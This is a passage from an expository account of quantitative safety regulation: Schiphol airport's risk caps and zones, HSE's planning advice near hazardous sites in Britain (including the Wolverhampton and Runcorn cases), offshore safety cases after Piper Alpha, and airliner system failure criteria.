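The 2003 law also required a limit on the traffic itself. The cabinet set it by decree, after giving parliament a chance to comment on the draft. Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat's *Luchthavenverkeerbesluit Schiphol*, the draft decree, capped the "total risk weight" at 9.724 tonnes a year. This is the average accident probability per movement multiplied by the combined maximum take-off weight of all movements. It can be read as the weight of aircraft expected to crash in a year. For 500,000 movements with an average weight of 100 tonnes and 0.15 accidents per million movements, it is

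500,000 × 100 × 0.15/1,000,000 = 7.5 tonnes

The cap came from a traffic scenario. According to the draft's explanatory note, such scenarios started from the aviation industry's forecast, which officials scaled where necessary to meet the legal conditions. NLR supplied the method, parliament set the condition about homes, and ministers adopted the cap.

If traffic exceeds the cap, a government inspector must intervene whether or not anyone is to blame, for example by ordering the airport to reduce its capacity. A company that ignores the order risks a fine. The inspector must also report on how the total develops, under the *Regeling milieu-informatie luchthaven Schiphol*.

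The cap limits the total risk weight to almost twice its 1990 level, which Post and colleagues put at about 5 tonnes. Ministers could reconcile this with the promise because the measure does not account for where aircraft crash. The average weight of aircraft crashing each year could therefore rise without putting more homes inside the contour.

### Why homes near the runway could stay

A second decree divided the land around the airport into zones. Inside the 1-in-100,000 contour, the government buys and demolishes homes, but only after the residents leave. Parliament had passed a motion against forcing out anyone who lived there when the decree took effect. In 2015 the zone still had 17 homes. Inside the larger 1-in-a-million contour, existing homes may stay, new homes are banned, and new offices may have at most 22 workers per hectare.

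The limit for new homes near Schiphol matches the national norm of 1 in a million. The demolition threshold for existing homes is ten times looser than the one for homes near factories. Bijsterbosch and Vinkx explain that the stricter threshold would have meant demolishing parts of Aalsmeer, Amstelveen and Zwanenburg, and that the government considered the social consequences too great.

The small number of lives at stake supports the government's position. About 1,000 homes stood in the larger zone in 2015. If each had 2.2 residents with an average risk of 3 in a million a year, crashes would kill an average of one resident about every 150 years. But few lives were at stake near factories either, and there the government put equal protection first. A resident of Zwanenburg could fairly ask why the right to that protection depended on how many neighbours would also have to move.

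The zones also date from 2004, and flight paths and traffic have changed since. Bijsterbosch and Vinkx found places outside the building-restriction zone where the risk could exceed 1 in a million in some years. Noise rules limited new homes there, but nothing restricted other buildings. Bijsterbosch and Vinkx recommended that the ministry check the contours regularly, for example every five years.

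### The group-risk norm that parliament wanted

The 1995 planning decision contained no norm for group risk. The cabinet argued that a comparable norm was impossible because an airport differed too much from a factory. A factory accident affects the immediate surroundings, while an aircraft can crash into a crowd many kilometres from the runway. Researchers then looked for a practical way to express the group risk of aviation as a single number and compare it with a limit, but found none.

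Parliament was not satisfied and amended the aviation bill to require a new statistical model of the causes of accidents by 2005. After that, the group risk calculated with the model could not exceed the 1990 level.

In November 2003 the junior environment minister, Pieter van Geel, told parliament that this was unworkable. Experts expected the new model to give almost the same results as the existing one. NLR had calculated that, even with 600,000 flights, group risk would have stayed close to the 1990 level if nobody had built anything around the airport since then, but developers had built housing estates and offices. RIVM expected a crash killing more than 40 people on the ground to be about five times as likely in 2010 as in 1990, even with the agreed building restrictions, and eight times as likely without them.

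Van Geel wrote that to keep the promise, the government would have to either cut back the airport drastically or stop new building over a large area and demolish some offices built since 1990. He assumed that parliament had not intended this, and thought it should have tested whether its amendment was feasible.

He was probably right about the cost, but the new districts and offices complied with the government's own national planning policy. The government had promised that risk would not grow, yet it allowed the flights and buildings that increased it, and then used that increase as a reason to give up the norm.

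The government proposed to remove the requirement from the law. Socialist Party members objected that people living and working near Schiphol had a right to safe surroundings. In a later Tweede Kamer debate, the Labour MP Duivesteijn said that setting a norm for group risk was the government's responsibility. Parliament had tried to set the level itself, but depended on ministries and their researchers to say whether the airport could meet it.

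### What the evaluations found

Post and colleagues, writing for RIVM, estimated that the chance of a crash killing more than 40 people on the ground had doubled, from 1 in 26,000 a year in 1990 to 1 in 13,000 in 2005. About 90 percent of the group risk fell on 12 square kilometres, or 3 percent of the built-up area. The risk grew because both air traffic and the number of people working nearby increased. The 2005 estimate assumed that airlines would use the full noise allowance, with 537,000 flights, which they did not. However, it left out the roughly 55,000 people who worked at the airport.

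In 2017 the Dutch Safety Board concluded that the policy did too little for residents' safety. The limit on individual risk hardly influenced the aviation industry, and group risk had no clear standard. The board asked for standards the government could enforce.

Bijsterbosch and Vinkx, whom the ministry commissioned to respond to these findings, confirmed that the limit had no practical effect. The cabinet had raised the ceiling from 781 homes to 3,300 by recalculating the protection offered by the first decree with a corrected model, new assumptions about weather and runway use, and the housing stock of 2005. The old and new methods count differently, so the increase does not mean that the limit is four times as lenient. But the new ceiling includes homes built between 1990 and 2005, so the promise is no longer measured against the number of people who lived there in 1990.

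The airport had about 1,000 homes inside the contour, far below the ceiling. Bijsterbosch and Vinkx estimated that its traffic could double to about a million flights a year before it reached the ceiling, but noise rules would stop that growth long before then.

They saw the gap as evidence of success, because the accident rate had fallen faster than traffic had grown. They argued correctly that the government did not need a stricter norm to meet its target, but they did not question the target itself. A limit based on 1990 risk levels lets the airport grow until the extra traffic cancels out all later improvements in aircraft safety.

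Group risk looked worse. Bijsterbosch and Vinkx estimated that with 500,000 flights, the chance of at least 10 deaths on the ground would be 1.7 times the 1990 level. The chance of at least 40 deaths would be more than three times the 1990 level, or once in 7,645 years. The Dutch line for a factory allows that many deaths once in 1.6 million years, so the airport's group risk is about 200 times as high. The line was meant for one site, not a region with several cities, so the comparison is harsh, but it helps to explain why ministers did not apply the line to Schiphol.

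The Buitenveldert runway contributed most to the risk of large disasters, although it was one of the less used runways. Aircraft landing on it pass over Amstelveen and the Bijlmer, where offices, a concert hall and a football stadium now stand near the flats.

Herlaar (2020), in *Groepsrisico Schiphol*, another study for the ministry, found that group risk had stayed about level since 2005. Safer aircraft had offset a 50 percent increase in the daytime population. But the 2005 figure again assumed the maximum permitted traffic, over 100,000 flights more than actually took place, so the real risk had probably risen. Herlaar expected group risk to fall by 10 to 30 percent in future, but had no data on planned offices and factories, the kind of building that had contributed most to the earlier increase.

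### The position in 2025 and 2026

The government has not adopted the group-risk norm that the Safety Board said was missing. Since January 2018, municipalities in a wide zone around Schiphol have had to explain how their building plans take account of a crash with many victims. A similar duty applies to plans near factories. Municipal councils still decide whether to approve the plans, and they may want new offices built.

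Ministers are also revising the decree on air traffic. NLR's *Expert Opinion grenswaarden LVB 2025* (2025) describes a plan to add places around the airport where noise limits apply. A parliamentary committee questioned the infrastructure minister about the draft in February 2026. The minister replied on 15 April that the decree contains limits on noise, third-party risk and local air pollution (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

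The law still requires each new decree to protect residents at least as well as the first, as the government confirmed in a 2023 answer published by the Tweede Kamer. The ministry has expressed the required protection from third-party risk as the ceiling of 3,300 homes.

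## British land use near hazardous sites: the regulator advises and the council decides

British councils decide whether to allow new homes near hazardous sites. They must consider advice from HSE, the safety regulator, but they can reject it. HSE chose the risk levels behind the advice but cannot refuse planning permission. Unlike Dutch councils, British councils are not bound by a national risk limit for these homes.

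This division of power took shape after the 1974 explosion at Flixborough. The government's Advisory Committee on Major Hazards proposed that HSE advise on building near dangerous sites and that local planning authorities, usually councils, continue to decide. The Seveso II directive of 1996, named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976, later required land-use controls across the European Union. Article 13 of its successor, Seveso III (2012), is meant to keep an adequate distance between hazardous sites and new homes, but it sets no numerical risk level, so member states could comply in different ways. Britain has since left the EU, but HSE still describes Seveso III as the main legal driver of its planning work.

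### Drawing the zones

A company that wants to keep large quantities of a dangerous chemical needs a "hazardous substances consent", normally from the same council that decides planning applications nearby. HSE advises on the consent and can recommend conditions. It then calculates the risk around the site, assuming the operator holds the maximum quantity the consent allows, and draws three contours on a map.

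| Zone | Yearly chance of a "dangerous dose" or worse at the zone's outer edge |
|---|---|
| Inner | 10 in a million |
| Middle | 1 in a million |
| Outer | 0.3 in a million |

A dangerous dose is an exposure, for example to toxic gas or heat, that would severely distress everyone, leave a substantial number needing medical attention and some needing hospital treatment, and kill about 1 percent. The contours therefore do not show the risk of death. If every accident that reached a house at the edge of the inner zone gave the residents exactly a dangerous dose, their risk of death would be

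10/1,000,000 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million a year

Some accidents would give people at HSE's inner contour a much larger dose, so their true risk of death is higher, though still below 10 in a million. A council that set its limit at a 10-in-a-million risk of death would therefore allow homes closer to the plant than that contour.

HSE defended the measure at a 2025 public inquiry into housing in Runcorn, according to the inspector's report, which the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government (2026) released in redacted form. HSE argued that people also care about serious injury, and that the risk of death is hard to calculate for a population in which some people are much more sensitive than others. These are good reasons to count injuries, but the measure makes it difficult to compare the risk from a chemical plant with the risk from an airport.

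HSE explained the basis of its risk levels in a 1989 discussion document, which drew on work by the Royal Society and the Advisory Committee. Its inner-zone value is a tenth of its general limit of 1 in 10,000. The inspector at Runcorn agreed with the two main reasons for the stricter figure: people near a chemical site do not choose the risk, and they get no immediate benefit from it. The first reason is less obviously true of people who buy a new flat there, though few buyers are likely to have seen HSE's map.

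### From the zone to the advice

HSE also gives each development a sensitivity level. Most ordinary workplaces are Level 1, because the people there are usually fit and easy to organise in an emergency. Small housing developments are Level 2, larger ones and most schools and care homes are Level 3, and big hospitals and football grounds are Level 4. The zone and the level together determine the advice.

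| Sensitivity level | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not advise against | Does not advise against | Does not advise against |
| 2 | Advises against | Does not advise against | Does not advise against |
| 3 | Advises against | Advises against | Does not advise against |
| 4 | Advises against | Advises against | Advises against |

In the middle zone, HSE does not advise against housing with no more than 30 homes and no more than 40 homes per hectare, which it classes as Level 2. A scheme of 24 flats on 0.8 hectares, or 30 per hectare, meets both limits. If the developer fits the same 24 flats on 0.4 hectares, the density rises to 60 per hectare, the scheme becomes Level 3 and HSE advises against it. A scheme with more than 30 homes is Level 3 at any density. Blocks of flats in towns usually exceed 40 homes per hectare, so HSE will advise against most of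 them in the middle zone.

In most cases a council officer enters the details in a web application and receives the advice without an HSE specialist looking at the proposal. This is quick and treats applicants alike, but it also lets developers design around the rules. If a scheme crosses a zone boundary, HSE normally treats all of it as being in the more dangerous zone. It makes an exception if less than 10 percent of the site is there, or if that part contains only things like parking, gardens and access roads. A developer can therefore sometimes change the advice by swapping the positions of the flats and the car park, which also moves people further from the hazard.

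### When a council disagrees

Under government guidance, councils should not override HSE's advice "without the most careful consideration", and a court ruled in 1999 that they should give great weight to technical advice from bodies like HSE. A council in England or Wales that intends to grant permission against HSE's advice must tell HSE first. HSE can then ask the responsible minister to "call in" the application, which means taking over the decision. In Scotland the council notifies the Scottish ministers, who can call in the application themselves.

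HSE describes such requests as very rare and normally makes them only in cases of exceptional concern. Otherwise it lets the council go ahead, as long as the council has understood and considered the advice. HSE's account of the method does not give the number of requests or how often councils override its advice. It cites an external review, which found that planning inspectors largely upheld HSE's risk policies on appeal. But applicants bring these appeals, usually because a council has refused permission, so the review provides little evidence about councils that approved building against HSE's advice.

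Councils differ in how closely they follow HSE's advice. In the dispute behind *Unicoin (Dartford) Ltd, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State*, the council had refused permission on safety grounds alone, relying entirely on HSE's response. Halton Borough Council, which covers Runcorn, has its own risk policy. HSE told the Runcorn inquiry that Halton could not name a case in which it had followed HSE's advice and refused a scheme that met that policy.

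Ministers do not always side with HSE either. An extension to the Oval cricket ground in London got permission even though the minister saw no grounds for dismissing HSE's method. Cornerstone Barristers' *Government nuclear policy and Nuclear Inspectorate concerns considered by Secretary of State* (2018) reports that a minister also allowed new housing near the nuclear site at Aldermaston, where separate planning arrangements apply. HSE's nuclear inspectors had opposed the housing at a planning inquiry, the first at which they had appeared in their 50-year history.

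### Student flats in Wolverhampton

In September 2007 Wolverhampton City Council consulted HSE about four proposed blocks of student flats with 668 bedrooms, which the council considered important for regenerating the city centre. The nearest block would stand about 95 metres from a liquefied petroleum gas depot. HSE's software produced advice against granting permission.

The council granted permission in August 2008 without taking safety advice of its own. It was required to warn HSE beforehand but failed to do so, and did not tell HSE afterwards. In *R (Health & Safety Executive) v Wolverhampton City Council*, the Supreme Court judge Lord Carnwath (2012) records that HSE found out in December, when three of the blocks were well advanced and work on the fourth, the closest to the gas, had not begun.

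HSE asked the council to revoke the permission. A council can do this until the building is finished, but it has to compensate the developer. Wolverhampton refused in May 2009, and HSE went to court. *R (Health & Safety Executive) v Wolverhampton City Council*, a case summary by the barristers at Landmark Chambers, reports that the High Court criticised the council for failing to notify HSE and giving inadequate reasons, but refused to stop students living in the finished blocks. The judge also called HSE's delay in taking legal action "inexcusable", according to Estates Gazette.

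HSE did better in the Court of Appeal in 2010. According to Landmark Chambers' *The Health & Safety Executive v Wolverhampton City Council & Anor*, the court found it irrational that the council had never considered stopping only the fourth block. The council had to reconsider, but a majority of the judges said it could take the cost of compensation into account. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed HSE's appeal on that point in July 2012. According to the press summary of its judgment, *The Health and Safety Executive v Wolverhampton City Council* (2012), a public authority generally has to consider whether the cost of an action is proportionate to its aim, and revoking a permission amounts to buying it back.

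That is a sensible rule for spending public money, but it allows a council that ignored HSE's advice to cite the cost of reversing its own decision as a reason to let it stand. A minister can also revoke a permission, but the council still pays. HSE therefore has most influence before the council grants permission, and in Wolverhampton it lost the chance to use that influence because the council did not tell it what was happening.

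### Buncefield and the growth of towns around old sites

On 11 December 2005, explosions and fires destroyed much of the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. Nobody died, but the blast severely damaged nearby homes and businesses. When the depot opened about 40 years earlier, there were few houses and no commercial buildings close to it. Councils later allowed more houses and commercial buildings there. HSE's planning advice for such depots had not covered violent explosions.

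HSE responded by adding a fourth zone around large petrol storage sites, extending 150 metres from the walls around the tanks. HSE advises against even ordinary workplaces in this zone, according to the extended matrix in its *Land use planning advice around large scale petrol storage sites*.

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board proposed a much larger reform in its *Recommendations on land use planning and the control of societal risk* (2008). It supported leaving decisions with local authorities, but criticised the system for having no way to account for the total population around a site. It wanted HSE to replace the dangerous dose with the risk of death, and councils to consider societal risk when deciding applications. HSE would draft guidance on tolerable levels of societal risk, to be agreed nationally. The board also wanted site operators to do more of the risk assessment,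 with HSE checking their work.

The flats example shows why the board was worried. Twenty separate applications for 30 homes each, spread over 20 years, could put 600 homes in a middle zone without anyone having decided that 600 homes there was a good idea. HSE would advise against a single application for 31 homes, but if the density stayed low, it would not advise against any of the twenty.

HSE acknowledges that its web application cannot take account of such gradual growth, and expects councils to do so. Government guidance also tells councils to watch for large schemes that developers have split into small ones. But a council that has approved 19 small schemes will struggle to explain why the twentieth is too dangerous, especially when it adds so little to the total.

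Opinions differed on whether societal risk needed its own rule. A research report published by HSE concluded that strict control of individual risk in the inner zone around large petrol depots would make further limits on societal risk unnecessary. This argument is plausible for petrol depots, where the greatest danger is close to the tanks, but weaker for a chlorine plant, because toxic gas can drift across a town where each resident's own risk is small.

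Ministers agreed after a public consultation in 2007 that HSE should include societal risk in its advice. But HSE's method still relies on the dangerous dose and the three zones. It accounts for the number of people at risk mainly through the size of the proposed development, not the population already living around the site. HSE last revised the method in April 2025, but only to add cycle paths, bridleways and footpaths to the list of developments it classifies.

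### The Runcorn decision of 2026

The best argument for leaving the decision with councils is that HSE has no responsibility for housing or jobs. In Halton, 26 percent of residents live in the most deprived tenth of areas in England, and about one in seven lives inside an HSE zone. If the council always followed HSE's advice, it would have to give up much of the larger-scale housing it might want in those places. The population at risk can also fall. Almost 15,000 people in the borough were no longer in a zone after two chemical plants closed, and the population of the remaining zones fell by 2.7 percent.

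Halton therefore set its own limit in its local plan, a risk of death of 10 in a million a year, based on the level used around airports. It normally considers new homes acceptable where the risk is below that limit. An inspector who examined an early version of this policy apparently believed it was compatible with HSE's approach, because HSE had withdrawn its objection. There is no record of why HSE did so.

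The policy's most serious test was an application by the company SOG to build up to 545 homes on and beside a business park near the Runcorn chemical works. The site was in HSE's inner zone, but the planned buildings were outside Halton's contour. A quarter of the homes would be affordable, and SOG expected jobs on the site to rise from about 1,200 to 2,200. Halton's planning committee would have approved the scheme, but the government called it in on 19 September 2024 because of HSE's safety objection.

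The inquiry inspector found that HSE's and the council's maps were both discredited, and gave only limited weight to a simulation commissioned by SOG. HSE had based its zones on a 1994 assessment that used computer models it no longer considered scientifically credible, and the council had based its contour on an update of the same assessment. SOG's simulation was more detailed and included the hill between the chemical works and the homes, but SOG had not tested it against gas releases over hilly ground or given HSE the model to check.

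The parties also disagreed about which chemicals to count. The council argued that the works now held less than its consents allowed. HSE replied that the operators could use their full entitlement again, and that new homes might later prevent the works from expanding. The council could have tried to reduce the consents, although it might have had to pay compensation. The Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government noted that the council had made no material changes to them.

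The planning minister, Matthew Pennycook, refused permission on 9 March 2026. He accepted that the scheme complied with the local plan overall, including its risk policy, and gave substantial weight to the housing and the economic benefits. But he gave more weight to SOG's failure to show that the risk of death and serious injury would be insignificant. He considered the societal risk very high but agreed that this alone would not rule out the development.

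The decision effectively put the burden of proof on the developer. That is reasonable because homes, once built, are very expensive to remove, as Wolverhampton found. It is less fair that SOG had to make up for the lack of a reliable official map, since keeping the zones up to date was HSE's job. HSE has been developing a replacement model that would enlarge the zones around the works.

Local people could not hear most of the arguments about their safety because the inquiry sat largely in private for reasons of national security, with one day open to the public. The refusal also did not make the thousands of people already living in Weston Village, which lies within HSE's inner zone, any safer.

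## Offshore oil and gas: criteria proposed by operators after Piper Alpha

HSE can stop an oil platform from operating, whereas it can only advise a council against approving homes beside a chemical works. When it gained its power over platforms in the 1990s, it left most of the acceptance criteria to the companies that ran them. This arrangement came out of the inquiry into Piper Alpha, the worst accident in the history of offshore oil.

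### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988 gas condensate leaked on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental Petroleum, and exploded. The explosion damaged the safety systems and started a large oil fire. After about 20 minutes the fire burned through a pipe connected to a neighbouring platform, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, and the escaping gas formed a huge jet of flame. AIChE's *Piper Alpha Case History* records that 165 of the 226 people on board died. Two rescuers also died.

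Most of the victims suffocated in the accommodation block after smoke cut them off from the lifeboats. Most of the survivors climbed down ropes or jumped into the sea. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that fewer people might have died if someone had told them to get out any way they could.

Cullen reported in November 1990, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, summarised his findings in the House of Commons (Hansard, 1990). Cullen found that Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe and had not prepared the crew for a major emergency. The Department of Energy had inspected Piper Alpha regularly and had successfully prosecuted Occidental, but it had not paid enough attention to how the company managed safety. Until then, inspectors had enforced one set of rigid rules on every installation (Oil & Gas Journal,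 *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea*, 1991).

The Department was responsible for both oil production and safety. Critics saw a conflict of interest, but Wakeham said Cullen had found no evidence of the Department putting production before safety. Cullen recommended "on balance" that HSE take over safety. He was harsher about the inspectors. The opposition spokesman Frank Dobson quoted him as calling them "inadequately trained, guided and led", and said the Department had employed only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations.

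Piper Alpha is therefore weak evidence that a ministry promoting an industry will deliberately regulate it leniently. Neglect is a more plausible charge. Dobson alleged that the Department spent more on publicity than on its North Sea safety inspectors.

### The safety case

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations, and HSE took over offshore safety in April 1991. Under *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, the company responsible for each installation had to send HSE a safety case. In it, the company identified the possible major accidents, assessed their risks and argued that it had made those risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE accepted the case if it was satisfied with the argument. From 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation without an accepted case.

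Wakeham defended this approach in a Commons debate (Hansard, 1991). He argued that installations differed too much for anyone to write detailed rules for every situation, and that rigid rules would hold back better safety technology.

Some in the industry objected to HSE's power to reject a safety case, because chemical plants on land only had to submit a safety report. Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division, argued for HSE in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration of safety and then decline to judge it. The division needed more staff to judge the cases, so it grew from about 100 in April 1991 to 226 a year later, and planned to reach 400.

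### Which numbers came from HSE

Cullen specified only one use of quantified risk assessment. He wanted companies to calculate the risk of losing the temporary refuge, usually the accommodation block, where a crew can shelter while deciding whether to fight a fire, wait or leave. The calculation also had to cover the escape routes and lifeboats, and show that the installation met "acceptance standards".

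*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* required each company to describe its refuge but did not say how reliable the refuge had to be. HSE gave a figure for this in guidance. While the regulations were still in draft, Pape (1992), HSE's head of offshore safety analysis, wrote in *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* that companies would set their own criteria for judging risk. He wrote that HSE did not intend to produce any, except "initially" for the refuge, and that companies would eventually set that criterion too.

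HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* shows that by 2006 the companies had settled on common values for some of their own criteria.

| Criterion | Who chose it | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest individual risk for a worker | Operator | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Chance of losing the refuge too early | HSE, at first | Below 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Time the refuge must last | HSE, at first | At least one hour |
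| Spending to prevent one death | Operator, but HSE set a minimum | About £6 million |
| Performance of fire and evacuation equipment | Operator | No common value |

The operators had less freedom than the table suggests. Their usual limit on individual risk was the one HSE had already published for workers in any industry. A company that proposed 1 in 500 would have had to defend it to HSE, which had called such a risk intolerable. HSE had based its limit partly on the risks offshore oil workers had faced.

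The £6 million figure is six times the value HSE then placed on preventing a death. Companies used the multiple to allow for gross disproportion and for the public's concern about accidents that kill many people. HSE treated this multiple as a minimum and expected a higher one in some cases, such as very novel designs.

The consultation on the regulations drew more than 100 responses, including objections from companies to the refuge standard. Some companies thought HSE had designed the standard for large platforms like Piper Alpha and that it was too inflexible for small or mobile ones. HSE agreed to consider each installation's circumstances, but refused to make everything negotiable. Barrell pointed out that Cullen had wanted tough acceptance standards.

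### Calculating the loss of a refuge

Suppose an operator finds three kinds of accident that could make the refuge uninhabitable within an hour.

| Accident | How often it happens | Chance that the refuge fails | Refuge lost, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fire, with smoke drawn in through the ventilation | Once in 50 years | 1 in 50 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Explosion that breaches a wall | Once in 500 years | 1 in 10 | 2 in 10,000 |
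| Burning gas from a pipeline | Once in 2,000 years | 1 in 2 | 2.5 in 10,000 |
| Total | | | 8.5 in 10,000 |

The total is below HSE's benchmark of 1 in 1,000, or 10 in 10,000, so the refuge passes. An inspector then asks about ship collisions. If a collision that brings down the platform is expected once in 5,000 years, it adds 2 in 10,000. The total rises to 10.5 in 10,000, and the refuge fails. The operator could bring the total back to 8.5 by fitting ventilation dampers that fail half as often, or it could argue that collisions are rarer than the inspector thinks. That argument would be hard to settle, because HSE still considered the industry's models and data for ship collisions inadequate in 1995.

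The benchmark fits the limit on individual risk fairly well. A worker who spends half the year on a platform that only just meets it, and who would certainly die if the refuge failed, runs a risk of

1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 2,000 a year

This uses up half of the 1 in 1,000 limit and leaves the rest for helicopter flights, falls and other accidents.

Like HSE's limit for each nuclear plant, the benchmark applies to each installation and does not cap the total risk from all of them. HSE received safety cases for 216 existing installations. If all of them had only just met the benchmark, a refuge would have failed somewhere in British waters about every five years.

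### Norway and the case against operators' criteria

Norwegian regulations went further and required operators to set their own acceptance criteria for major accidents and environmental harm. This followed from the principle of internal control, which makes the operator fully responsible for finding and controlling hazards. By 2004 Norwegian companies had used risk analysis for more than 20 years and had tied it closely to such criteria, according to Hokstad, Vatn and colleagues (2004).

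Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, argued that authorities should set the criteria instead of companies. In Norway, the criterion a company picks determines when it must add safety measures. They used expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. A company and society value the outcomes of an accident differently because the company does not bear all the losses, so a criterion that suits the company will not generally serve society.

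For example, a blowout might cost the operator £1 billion and everybody else £2 billion. A new valve costing £2 million a year would lower the yearly chance of a blowout by 1 in 1,000. The valve would save society an expected £3 million a year, but only £1 million of that would go to the operator, which would lose money by fitting it. An operator free to choose its own criterion therefore has a reason to pick one that its installation can meet without the valve.

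In Britain, HSE sets general limits on risk, but offshore companies formally state their own criteria, much as applicants for American reactors may now propose their own measure of risk. Abrahamsen and Aven mentioned Britain as a country where the authorities set the criteria, which is true of HSE's limits but not of offshore criteria.

An operator's engineers know which valve sticks and which escape route fills with smoke, and the usual defence of operators' criteria is that the operator knows the installation best. That knowledge is a good reason to let operators calculate the risk and choose the remedies, but it does not justify letting them decide whether a worker should face a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year.

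Chauncey Starr had argued that the owners of nuclear plants have a great deal to lose from an accident. Offshore operators do too, but this did not prevent the Piper Alpha disaster.

Another objection is that a fixed number encourages companies to adjust their calculations until they pass, and some have done so. HSE's *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)*, an instruction to inspectors, describes how some companies or their consultants assessed platforms with no permanent crew. They multiplied the refuge's yearly failure frequency by the share of the year when people were on board. A refuge that would fail once in 500 years does not meet a threshold of once in 1,000 years, but if people were there a tenth of the time, the safety case would show one failure in 5,000 years and the refuge would pass.

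The method has some logic, since a refuge that fails on an empty platform kills nobody, and HSE accepts the same adjustment when a company calculates individual risk. But the refuge criterion is meant to test whether the shelter protects whoever is there, and visitors need it as much as a permanent crew does. HSE told inspectors to ask for a review when the unadjusted figure was near or above 1 in 1,000, and not to let companies recalculate it downwards without justification.

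Letting companies set the criterion would not solve this problem, because a company could then adjust either the calculation or the criterion in order to pass. Abrahamsen and Aven make the stronger case on who should set the maximum risk. The operators' strongest point is about risks below that maximum: old and new platforms differ so much in what they can reasonably improve that a single number would be too lax for some and too expensive for others.

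### What happened to the risks

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) gives the most detailed early evidence. It compares the calculated individual risk on 13 installations before and after planned improvements. Seven started above 1 in 1,000 a year, and only one would remain above that level. Four of the 13 show how much the results varied.

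| Installation | People on board | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel platform, 1978 | 155 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Steel platform, 1993 | 146 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Floating production unit, 1981 | 120 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Normally unmanned platform, 1990 | 7 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 190 |

HSE defined these figures for someone continuously exposed to the danger, so an occasional visitor to the unmanned platform would face a risk much lower than 1 in 190.

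For the 1978 platform, HSE counted the crew on leave as well as the crew on board, or 310 people. Expected deaths fell from 1.2 to about 0.26 a year. The platform then met the usual limit with little to spare, and the ALARP duty still applied. If another measure lowered everyone's risk by 1 in 10,000 a year for 20 years, it would prevent

310 × 1/10,000 × 20 = 0.62 deaths

At £6 million per death, the operator should be willing to pay about £3.7 million for it.

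Across the 13 installations, expected deaths fell by about 70 percent, from 4 a year to 1.2. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction. HSE acknowledged that their owners were also rebuilding them for commercial reasons.

The figures were the companies' own predictions, and the starting figure looks too high. The 13 installations had about 8 percent of the offshore workforce, so 4 deaths a year among them would mean about 50 a year across the industry, equal to the Piper Alpha death toll every three or four years. Either the estimates were pessimistic or these installations were unusually dangerous. HSE argued that many errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. That is true of errors that affect both figures equally, but not of overlooking a possible accident or counting on a planned improvement that doesn't work.

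HSE sometimes rejected a company's view of tolerable risk. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. HSE also questioned the upper boundary the operator of a fixed platform had chosen for the ALARP region, and the operator brought safety improvements forward by up to a year.

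By March 1995 HSE had formally raised 588 issues that would or might prevent it from accepting a safety case. In a small sample of cases, only about a tenth of the issues HSE raised led to tangible safety improvements. Companies dealt with the rest by clarifying their arguments or sending more information. HSE suggested, plausibly, that companies had already made many improvements because they expected scrutiny. It also found that companies lacked meaningful performance standards for such things as fire and gas detection, where they were free to set their own.

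By the end of 1995, the industry had spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion complying with the regulations, or roughly £45,000 per offshore worker. Managers generally supported safety cases, but some doubted the value of the risk calculations, which companies often bought from outside consultants.

Workers, who bore the risk, had less say than their employers. Employers' organisations signed a memorandum with HSE on how HSE would assess safety cases, and their senior managers met HSE's every two months. Workers elected safety representatives, whom companies had to consult, but about a third of the representatives felt inadequately informed about the safety case, and few regularly used any of their rights except the right to read it. In the 1991 debate, the MP Chris Mullin said that contract workers who asked about safety feared never being hired again. Wakeham asked for evidence,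 and the following year Parliament gave safety representatives legal protection against victimisation.

The head of HSE's offshore division wrote in 2006 that the number of incidents had fallen and that he believed the 1992 regulations had played a significant part. Companies had also redesigned equipment and reorganised their management after Piper Alpha, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from safety cases rather than from companies' reaction to the disaster.

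Regulations that took effect in April 2006 removed the specific requirement for quantified risk assessment. HSE insisted that the change did not lower the standard, and told companies to explain why they had chosen numbers or judgement for each risk. It also warned that a company using calculations to justify leaving out a safety measure would have to explain in detail why it trusted them if engineering judgement or good practice favoured the measure.

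## Aircraft systems: the one-in-a-billion criterion and the committees behind it

The manufacturer of a large airliner must show that any system failure capable of destroying the aircraft is "extremely improbable". Regulators usually take this to mean no more than about one chance in a billion per hour of flight. British officials derived the number from their work on Concorde in the 1960s. Since the 1990s, committees of industry experts and regulators have drafted the American rules that go with it.

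### The worse the failure, the rarer it must be

The American rule is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards for large aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces. It deals with failure conditions, meaning the effects of system failures on the aircraft and the people in or near it. For example, losing all the cockpit displays is one failure condition, whatever combination of faults causes it. The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), grades these conditions by severity.

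| Class | Typical effect | Wording | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a small number of people seriously hurt or killed | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
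| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

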